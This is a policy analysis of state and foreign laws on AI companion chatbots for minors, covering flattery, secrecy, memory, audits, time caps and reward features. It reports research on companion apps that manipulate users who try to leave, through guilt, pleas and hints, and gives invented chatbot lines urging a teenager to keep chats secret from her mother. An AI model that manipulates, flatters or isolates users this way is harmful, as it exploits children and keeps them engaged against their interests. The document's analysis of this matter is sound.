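The strictest design was California's AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025. It would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm. A language model composes each reply from statistical patterns, so its developer can make harmful replies rare but can seldom rule them out. Read literally, the bill might therefore have kept minors from using any chatbot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and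 Consumer Protection quotes Newsom's warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) allows an operator to serve minors if it has measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the behaviors the act lists. This is much milder than what some lawyers have reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) described a ban on offering minors any companion foreseeably capable of listed harms, and Tobey and colleagues, who work at the same firm, repeated the description in September. The act also covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, so Connecticut does not belong among the states that regulate any bot that simulates conversation.

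New York forbids operators from providing minors with any of twelve listed features, with no exception for operators that took sensible precautions. California's Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen behaviors.

If a chatbot sends minors 10 million replies a day and one in a million encourages self-harm, minors receive ten such replies a day. All four texts list encouraging self-harm as a behavior.

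- Under AB 1064, the operator could not have offered the chatbot to minors at all if it could foresee those replies.
- In New York, the attorney general could seek up to $250,000 for each day if every reply counted as a violation. The operator could answer that the law forbids "design features" and that a rare mistake is not a feature, but the definition covers features that produce such a reply "at any point".
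- In California, the operator would be in the clear if its preventive measures were reasonable.
- In Connecticut, it would be in the clear if its measures met industry standards, which the law does not define. They could be formal standards or just whatever other companies do.

From July 2027, California will also require an operator to complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot to users in the state. The assessment must summarize the results of any tests for physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children. It must also describe how the operator tested and, if the operator relied only on publicly available tests, explain why. The operator must then reduce the risks it found and publish a child safety policy, but it does not have to publish the assessment.

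### How New York's bill changed

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), appeared in January and would have stopped a chatbot from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe itself when talking to a minor. This was evidently meant to make the chatbot harder to mistake for a friend. But a chatbot can be cold or seductive with or without the first person, and the rule would have made ordinary help sound strange.

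Legislators dropped two of the draft's bans from the final text, the *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). These were the pronoun ban and the ban on playing any real or fictional character. A chatbot may now play a character for a minor, such as a talking calculator, as long as it does not suggest that the character is human, alive or capable of human emotions. That condition still rules out human characters such as Juliet.

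Other changes made the bill stricter. The draft restricted flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, but the final law restricts all flattery. Legislators also added a ban on misleading minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". But, oddly, they removed substantial physical harm to others from the list of things a chatbot may not promote, although California and Connecticut both cover it.

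### One reply under three laws

In this invented example, a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she ate lunch alone again, though a girl called Maya smiled at her. The operator knows the user's age, and no parent has changed her settings. The table shows whether each law, on a plain reading, restricts each sentence of the chatbot's reply.

| The chatbot's sentence | New York | California | Connecticut |
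|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry lunch was so lonely." | Unclear: "sorry" may suggest an emotion | No | No |
| "You're the kindest, funniest person I've ever talked to." | Yes, as flattery | Yes, as disproportionate praise | Only if meant to keep her talking |
| "I missed you today." | Yes, as a human emotion | Probably, as a claim to feel emotion | Probably not, unless she is trying to leave |
| "Did your brother apologize for last week?" | Yes, because it uses personal information from an earlier session | Yes, because memory is off by default | No |
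| "Nobody at school understands you like I do." | Yes, as a personal relationship | Yes, as a claim of special understanding | Only if meant to isolate her or make her dependent |
| "Let's not tell your mom that we talk." | Yes, as secrecy | Yes, as concealing use | Only if meant to keep her talking |
| "I think you should ask Maya to eat with you tomorrow." | Yes, as a personal opinion | No | No |

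New York restricts at least six of the seven sentences, including the most useful one. The operator could make that sentence comply by deleting "I think", but the change would make no difference to the girl.

Connecticut restricts at most three, because it treats most of these behaviors as manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction". A chatbot has no obvious intentions, so the state would probably have to prove the operator's intent, perhaps from design documents or the operator's training goals. FCC officials avoided a similar inquiry into why toy companies made cartoons.

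A restricted statement from a chatbot also does not by itself prove a violation in California or Connecticut, because the state would have to show that the operator's precautions were inadequate. One bad reply is weak evidence of that, but a hundred to the same question would be much stronger, so enforcement in those states will depend heavily on testing.

### Testing for feelings, flattery and secrecy

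Claimed feelings are the easiest of the three to test. An auditor can write conversations in which a teenager asks whether the chatbot missed her or whether it gets sad when she logs off, then count the replies that claim an emotion. The auditor would need to decide beforehand whether to count stock phrases such as "I'm happy to help".

To test for flattery, the auditor could submit a strong essay and a weak one with the same proud message from the student. If the chatbot praises both equally, the praise has little to do with the work. The auditor could also compare the chatbot's answers with people's answers, as Cheng and colleagues did. Neither test establishes when praise becomes "disproportionate to the context", California's wording. Still, that wording is an improvement on the June draft, which covered only flattery that served to optimize engagement and was likely to impair the child's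 autonomy. An auditor could hardly have proved both conditions from a transcript alone.

To test whether the chatbot encourages secrecy, the teenager in the script could say that her father will take her phone if he finds out about the chats. Cases are harder to judge when a child has good reason to keep something private. Suppose a gay teenager asks whether he has to come out to his parents, and the chatbot tells him he can wait until he is ready. New York restricts only encouraging secrecy about the chatbot itself, and California restricts only concealing its use, so both probably allow the answer. Connecticut's list includes encouraging a minor to withhold any information from a parent, so the operator would have to argue that the answer was not intended to prolong the conversation.

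The oddest results may appear only in long conversations. Peart and colleagues found that most assistants missed signs of distress spread over many messages. They sent every model the same scripted messages, so differences in the replies could not come from the user. They tested only responses to distress, but an auditor could write similar scripts to test for flattery or secrecy.

Someone still has to decide what a good reply is. Peart and colleagues cite research in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to people in distress and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, engagement and cultural context. Auditors working for different companies probably won't agree either on how to judge a chatbot's compliments.

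An auditor also needs many test conversations. If 300 randomly chosen conversations produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate in conversations of that kind is below about 1%. But if minors have a million such conversations a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a month. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, roughly four times as many as Peart and colleagues ran. Software can easily produce that many, but people could not read them all, so another model would have to do most of the grading.

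### What critics and sponsors said about New York's list

The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, criticized an earlier version of the bill. It pointed out that a shopping assistant would have broken the pronoun rule by saying "I found three options for you." The group also opposed letting individuals sue and wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. Legislators conceded both points.

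Legislators did not accept other objections. In its memo, the group objected that an AI tutor could not say "I think you did a great job on that answer", and under the final law it probably still could not. The group also considered the limit on memory arbitrary. The law bars a chatbot from using health or other personal information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, so a tutor could have trouble remembering that a student has dyslexia. Legislators did add an exemption for research and technical tools, but only for those that cannot discuss anything else.

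CCIA's *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), a letter from a trade association of technology companies, argued that businesses could not tell in advance what counts as flattery or as a matter "personal to the user". CCIA also suggested that a ban on encouraging minors to self-isolate could stop a chatbot from giving basic public health advice. That reading is strained, since a court would probably distinguish staying home with measles from cutting off friends. CCIA wanted the law to protect only children under 13, which would have excluded Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer.

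The Future of Privacy Forum raised the same concern about vague terms in New York's and Connecticut's laws. Its *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut's law does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence" or the "evidence-based methods" that operators must use to detect a risk of suicide.

The sponsors mostly replied by citing the harm they wanted to prevent. Assemblymember Alex Bores said that lawmakers could no longer tell parents they were "not taking the safety of their children seriously" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" when she signed the bill (Gioino, 2026, *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*). These are reasons to pass a law, but they do not help an operator decide whether its tutoring chatbot may say "great job".

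A better reply is that the attorney general can clarify the terms by regulation. Her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from the bill's supporters. She can also add features that simulate companionship to those the law covers, which lets the state respond when companies invent new ones. The Business Council fairly objected that operators would have to follow rules that can keep changing. Operators also get only about nine weeks between Hochul's signature and January 1, when the law takes effect.

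California's committee defended its own bill by saying that it generally covered "abhorrent content" for which an adult speaking to a child would probably face legal action. That is a good argument for the rules on sexual content and self-harm, but it does not work for flattery, because adults don't face legal action for praising a child too much.

### Relational accountability

Even if the chatbot in the example avoided every restricted sentence, the girl might still talk to it every night instead of calling Maya. A list of forbidden outputs does little to prevent this, because no single reply causes the problem.

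*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) sorts existing rules into three groups: "locks and blocks", such as age checks and content filters; measures against unhealthy relationships; and ways of holding companies accountable. The paper proposes that laws combine all three and add a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. It argues that a company that profits from people's reliance on it has power over them and should therefore owe them more, as the law already expects of many people in positions of trust.

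Fraser and colleagues admire some of what OpenAI does voluntarily, such as moving a user in severe distress to a less emotive model, but object that outsiders cannot check or enforce these measures. They consider Australia's code the most balanced approach, because the industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. Companies there must report on compliance every year and employ dedicated safety staff. The paper discloses that Ciriello, one of the three researchers, has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator.

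A general duty would cover harms that no legislator thought to list, but companies would press for details until it became a list of specific rules. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in the United Kingdom, where a planned duty of care for online platforms became a set of fairly specific rules that protect companies that follow them. They would allow guidance on how to meet the duty, but following it would not be enough to protect a company from liability. That would leave companies unsure whether they had done enough, and a cautious one might exclude minors altogether.

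### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain's rules currently cover few of the chatbots that teenagers use most. According to Peart and colleagues, the Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside its definitions. If the government closes that gap, operators would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm. Assistants would then face rules similar to the crisis provisions in American laws, but nothing like New York's rules on friendship and flattery.

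The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Fraser and colleagues note that regulators otherwise treated companions as low-risk. The Act does ban AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. A companion that manipulated a lonely child into staying might violate this ban, but a regulator would have to show that the system materially distorted the child's behavior and was likely to cause significant harm. That would be much harder to prove than that the chatbot told the child it missed her.

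### Who can enforce the duties

| | New York | California (Adam's Law) | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors; a harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one | Set by the state's unfair trade practices law |
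| Risk assessment | Not required | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot | Not required |
| Outside audit | Not required | By 2029, then every two years | Not required |

New York's January draft would have let injured people sue for punitive damages. If a user self-harmed after a chatbot encouraged it, courts would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The final law has neither provision. The attorney general can still ask a court to make a company give up its profits from a violation, or destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data. For an AI company, losing a trained model could cost far more than the fines.

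California's penalties can also grow quickly with the number of children affected. If an operator negligently failed to take reasonable measures and 100,000 children were affected, prosecutors could seek up to $500 million. Families, however, can sue only over actual harm, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress. The final law omits the punitive damages that the June draft would have allowed. By contrast, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation, and that right still applies to the law's remaining duties, including the suicide protocol.

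Adam's Law requires the first audits by January 1, 2029, or before release for a chatbot that comes out later. An operator must also commission an audit before making a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows that the change would increase the danger to children. This gives the operator a reason not to find an increase.

The auditor checks whether the company has adopted and followed policies to comply with the law. The report must describe the tests behind those policies, but the law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot independently. The company can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets and children's conversations but will make a thorough audit slower.

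The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The company then writes its own summary for the attorney general, and an officer vouches for it "not under penalty of perjury". Even when the attorney general has cause to request the full report, the company may redact it. Any report the attorney general receives is confidential, but prosecutors can use it to enforce the law. In the June draft, every full report would have gone to the attorney general, who would have written rules for the audits and published an annual report on them.

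Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This spares small companies a large expense, but risk does not depend on revenue. Character Technologies, whose product featured in several of the best-known lawsuits, would probably have qualified for the exemption.

### Lawsuits under older laws

Before any state passed a chatbot law, families had begun suing chatbot companies under older rules, such as those that make companies liable for defective products. The judge in the lawsuit by Sewell Setzer's mother let a product liability claim go forward. The committee describes other cases, including one over the death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado whose family alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged her isolation. A Texas family alleges that the company's chatbots turned their autistic son against them.

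In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of these suits, which spared the families a trial but left no verdict on whether a chatbot's design was defective. The settlements did influence legislation, and the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* cited them as part of the background to the state's bill.

A lawsuit can uncover internal documents and transcripts that no audit summary would contain. But it comes after the injury, costs a family a great deal, and requires proof that the chatbot helped cause the harm. Adam's Law makes the evidence somewhat easier to obtain. An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years once it has responded to an imminent threat by notifying a parent or connecting the child to a crisis line, or once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of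 the conversations.

States can also sue under older laws. The eight that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accused it of hurting children and deceiving adults in violation of their consumer protection laws, according to ABC News. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI and a dozen other companies, demanding independent audits and procedures for recalling dangerous products. They also wanted companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, which none of the three state laws requires. A court could order something similar if the states win. Until then, the suit puts pressure on OpenAI but doesn't bind its competitors as a statute would.

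### The three designs and the record of television

California's approach most resembles the educational programming rules of 1991, under which stations described their own efforts. Advocates discovered that one station had listed *Super Mario Brothers 4* as educational, which they could do because the filing was open to them and they could watch the cartoon. A chatbot operator keeps its risk assessment in its own files, and outsiders cannot read the conversations. The audits improve on the television rules, since no independent examiner visited the stations. But the company pays the auditor, and a company that writes modest policies and follows them may do well in the audit.

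Connecticut leaves the level of protection largely to the industry, as the FCC did when it adopted the broadcasters' limits on advertising in 1974. Those limits worked fairly well because they were numerical and stations risked their licenses by exceeding them. Connecticut has no numerical limits, and operators have no license to lose. CCIA's letter mentions a 2025 international standard for managing online risks, and operators may well cite it as the industry standard. Under such a general standard, the state could end up arguing about whether a company had the right procedures while its chatbot kept telling children to keep secrets.

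New York's list most resembles the ban on host selling, which lasted because officials could spot violations by watching a program. They could also spot several of the listed features in a chatbot's conversations, including claims to be human, encouragement of secrecy and the use of old personal information. Violations of the rules on flattery and personal opinions are harder to identify, as they were under the FCC's old definition of an educational program, and the attorney general will probably have to define these rules narrowly to enforce them.

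The weakness of New York's new law is that companies don't have to report anything, or even answer a question like the one that exposed the *Team Hot Wheels* violations. The state will have a website for complaints, but a 15-year-old who likes her companion is unlikely to report it for flattering her. So the attorney general's staff will have to open test accounts and look for violations themselves.

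## Limits on time and engagement

A chatbot could follow every rule on flattery and secrecy and still take up a child's whole evening. Engagement limits address this more directly by capping the hours a child can chat or removing the features that keep the child chatting.

### How a companion keeps its users

A companion's memory gives a user a reason to come back to it, because a competing app would have no record of them. Companies also sell access to this memory. When Rauh and colleagues tested Paradot, the app displayed a notice that it was creating memories of the conversation, then prompted the user to upgrade before viewing them.

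Notifications bring back users who have closed the app. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning notifications on. Linky, Paradot and Replika also rewarded users for opening the app each day, and scored the "relationship" in levels that unlocked features such as greater intimacy. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it was likely to see the prices.

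Unlike daily rewards, flattery can arise without anyone designing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that it emerges when companies tune a model using human feedback, because people tend to favor agreeable answers. A company can delete a daily reward, but to reduce flattery it has to change the model or its instructions and then test the result.

### When the user says goodbye

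The best-studied technique is a companion's appeal to stay when someone tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. On three services, users did so in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. The heaviest users therefore give a companion the most chances to keep them from leaving.

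The researchers then had a language model play the user in six popular apps. In each app, it held 200 conversations, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye (37.4%) were emotionally manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which brings the rate across all six apps to 31%.

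In an experiment on the effect of manipulative replies, 1,161 American adults were asked to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table also shows whether each reply would be covered by Oregon's new law, which restricts appeals to guilt or sympathy when a minor wants to leave.

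| The companion's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time after goodbye | Average messages after goodbye | Does Oregon restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | Probably not |
| "Grabs" the user by the arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | Unclear |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | Probably |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | Probably |
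| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | Yes |
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 | No |

According to the paper's summary, manipulation raised engagement by "up to 14×". That multiple is large partly because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost no messages. Some people who sent extra messages were presumably just asking what the companion wanted to say. The most effective reply kept people for about 82 extra seconds, so the experiment does not show that such replies can keep someone for hours.

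The research shows that people stayed without enjoying themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to answer the more forceful replies. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so a limit on long sessions would not prevent this effect.

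Market pressure may not prevent it either. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated the company. They were more inclined to quit the app and warn others when the companion claimed to need the user or grabbed the user's arm, but not when it used the hint. In 1984 the FCC expected viewers to abandon stations that showed too many commercials, but users may not punish a tactic they hardly notice. All the participants were adults, and nobody has run the same experiment on teenagers.

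### Reminders and bans on rewards

The mildest rules only require reminders. California's SB 243 requires operators to remind known minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. A child who chats for two hours and 50 minutes, stops for dinner and starts again might never see a reminder. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports that Washington's law requires a notice every hour for minors, but the notice only has to state that the chatbot is artificial.

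Other states also restrict rewards. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) bars operators from giving minors points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals" to increase engagement. Lawmakers evidently had slot machines in mind, since people tend to keep playing when they cannot predict the next prize. But the daily rewards in Replika, Linky and Paradot arrive on schedule, so Idaho's ban would probably not cover them.

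Iowa's ban is nearly identical. Under the Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services*, the civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. An operator that gave unpredictable rewards to 100,000 children would therefore pay at most $5 per child, unless the actual damages were higher.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) closes the gap for daily rewards by requiring operators to take reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations delivered "on a variable schedule or otherwise" to maximize a minor's time with the companion. The law leaves enforcement to people injured by a violation. They can sue for at least $1,000 per violation but would have to prove that the rewards or affirmations were meant to maximize the minor's time.

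*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes Oregon's and Washington's laws as a next generation that regulates how companies optimize engagement. Both restrict the use of guilt and simulated distress when a minor tries to leave. As the table shows, Oregon's wording covers the reply that held people for the shortest time but probably misses the hint, which held them longest. Washington's law may cover the hint too. The version the state House passed, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), forbids manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship and gives guilt as only one example, so a prosecutor could argue that the hint is another.

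According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an early version of the bill would have required reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards, but the final law has no such rule. In 2026 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked California legislators to add a ban on rewards to Adam's Law, and they did not. From July 2027, companion apps in California will have to turn off notifications for children by default, but they will still be allowed to reward children for coming back every day.

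### California's default settings

The time limits in Adam's Law are the strictest of these rules. By default, a child can spend up to one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Push notifications are off, and the chatbot cannot draw on earlier conversations except for information needed to keep the child safe, such as a mention of suicide the day before.

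The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can continue a saved conversation, as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also appears to let operators turn on full memory by default at that age if they have effective safeguards, such as controls that keep the chatbot from returning to risky topics. The time and notification limits are the same for a 17-year-old as for an eight-year-old.

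Legislators made the notification rule stricter and the memory rule milder before passing the bill. The June draft would have barred notifications only during certain hours. It would also have required operators to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them.

The session limit may have little effect, because the law does not specify how long a child must stay away before a new session begins. If closing the app for a minute is enough, the limit only briefly interrupts the child halfway through the daily allowance.

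The daily limit has a larger gap because it applies to each company separately. A 14-year-old might use a general assistant, a companion app and a chatbot inside a social network, each run by a different company. Each company must stop her after two hours, but she could still chat for six hours a day without any of them breaking the law. She would not need to lie about her age or open a second account.

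No chatbot operator can see how long a child has spent on other companies' chatbots, but the child's phone can track the total. Apple and Google already let parents limit time across groups of apps, and California will soon require phones to send apps a user's age range. Legislators could ask phone makers to apply a similar combined limit to chatbots. It would not cover a school laptop, and it would require keeping a record of each child's chatbot use.

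### Gaming curfews in South Korea and China

Governments in Asia limited children's video gaming years before anyone proposed a cap on chatbots. South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from November 2011 until the end of 2021. Because a closing time applies to every game at once, no one has to add up a child's hours across companies.

Choi and colleagues evaluated the Korean ban in the *Journal of Adolescent Health* in 2018. They used a large annual survey of students from 2011 to 2015 to compare those the ban covered with older teenagers. In 2012 the younger group's internet use fell by only a few minutes a day more than the older group's, and the difference did not last. They found no meaningful gain in sleep.

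The survey asked about all internet use, so it could have missed a drop in late-night gaming if children spent that time online in other ways. The ban also did not cover most mobile games at a time when smartphones were spreading, and some children got around it by logging in with a parent's identity number. The Korean result is therefore good evidence against a curfew that covers only one kind of device and is easy to evade, but weaker evidence about a curfew that is hard to evade.

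China's limits were much tighter. In November 2019 the government restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned it between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, Zendle and colleagues used records of more than seven billion hours of play to test whether the 2019 limits reduced heavy gaming, which they defined as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. They found no reduction, and accounts were slightly more likely to show heavy play afterward. But the records did not include players' ages. Most players were presumably adults, whom the rules did not cover, so a real fall among children could have gone undetected.

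The 2021 limits seem to have had more effect, at least on children whom companies could identify. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of time spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. By then companies were checking players against a national identity system, and Tencent was also using face scans to catch children on adults' accounts. However, Tencent had a strong reason to show the government that it was complying, and a child playing undetected on a grandparent's account would count as an adult. The figure also does not show what children did with the time instead.

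A time limit therefore seems to depend heavily on the identity check used to enforce it. American states are unlikely to build an identity system like China's, and many of their residents would object if they tried.

### Virginia's one-hour default

Virginia's law on social media is the closest American precedent. From January 2026 it required platforms to limit users under 16 to one hour a day on each service, unless a parent chose a different limit. It had the same gap as California's cap, since a teenager with three social media apps would have had three hours a day.

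Virginia's law has produced no useful evidence on whether such a limit helps, because a judge blocked it less than two months after it took effect and the state still cannot enforce it.

### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would require a pop-up reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. Operators would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors, and guardians could limit the child's time on the service and see a summary of how the child used it. The draft would also forbid companies from designing services with the goal of addicting users or replacing human contact.

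Its rule on leaving is simpler than Oregon's. When a user asks to end the conversation, the service would have to stop promptly and could not obstruct the exit. Any attempt to prolong the conversation would break the rule, so an official would not have to decide whether a reply expressed guilt, loneliness or curiosity.

American legislators could copy this rule by allowing AI companions only a short, neutral farewell. They would need an exception for users in danger, since a teenager who writes "goodbye" after an hour of talking about death may be considering suicide.

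### Counting hours or changing features

Anyone with the records can check whether an operator has followed a cap on hours, which was also the main advantage of the old limits on advertising minutes. The operator's software can log how long each child chats and lock the account automatically at the limit. A cap also covers techniques nobody has invented yet, whereas an operator can get around a ban on particular rewards by switching to something the law does not mention.

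A time cap, however, does not change why the child wants to stay. Under a two-hour daily cap, the companion can still use every technique the law allows during those two hours, and the child may leave wanting more. Rules on features restrict the techniques that make her want to stay, such as messages pleading with her not to leave. They still allow her to finish a long history project with a chatbot that doesn't use those techniques.

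Features are often easier to check than critics suggest. To test notifications, Rauh and colleagues left each app unused for four hours, then for 25 hours, and recorded the messages it sent. Testing how apps reply to farewells takes more work, but De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 farewells per app, and their two coders agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative. The coders had written the categories themselves, so outsiders might agree less. Even so, a state could run this test on every popular companion app for a modest sum.

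The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argued that the state needed objective, testable requirements based on "concrete product features". That is a fair criticism of a rule against "excessive praise", which is hard to judge, but it applies less to rules on notifications or daily rewards, which are concrete features.

Social media regulation is increasingly aimed at specific features. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop notifications during school hours, as part of a settlement of up to $17 billion with states. California's new social media law requires companies to remove features such as infinite scrolling for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic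 Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban. A chatbot law could avoid that problem by naming a few features that chatbots can work without, such as daily rewards and pleas for the user to stay.

### Whether time is the right measure

Critics of caps argue that time spent is a poor measure of harm. A teenager can practice Spanish for two hours without ill effect, while a dangerous conversation about suicide may take five minutes. The kind of use also matters. In the Reddit posts that Agarwal and colleagues studied, disruption of everyday life was more common with AI coaches and guardians than with AI romantic partners, although coaching sounds safer.

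Defenders of a two-hour limit can reply that some harms depend on time. A child who chats until 2 a.m. loses sleep whatever the subject. Long conversations may also be riskier in themselves, since most of the assistants that Peart and colleagues tested missed signs of distress spread over many messages. Lost sleep is a reason for a closing time at night, and missed distress is a reason to limit the length of a conversation, but neither supports a limit of exactly two hours.

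The more serious objection is that a cap can cut off help. The California committee cites research in which people valued companions because they were always available, including during illness, after a loss, or when people had little access to human support. These people may well be among the heaviest users, so a cap would affect them more than a teenager who chats for ten minutes after school. Parents can raise the limit, but an isolated child's parents may be the least likely to do so.

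Lawmakers can keep the cap without leaving a child alone at a dangerous moment. The locked screen could show a crisis line, and the limit could wait until the operator has connected a child in immediate danger to a person. Adam's Law makes no exception to the time limit for a conversation about suicide, and it does not specify what a child should see when the time runs out. A child who depends on a chatbot for several hours a day also needs other help, and running out of time might lead someone to notice, but no study has tested this.
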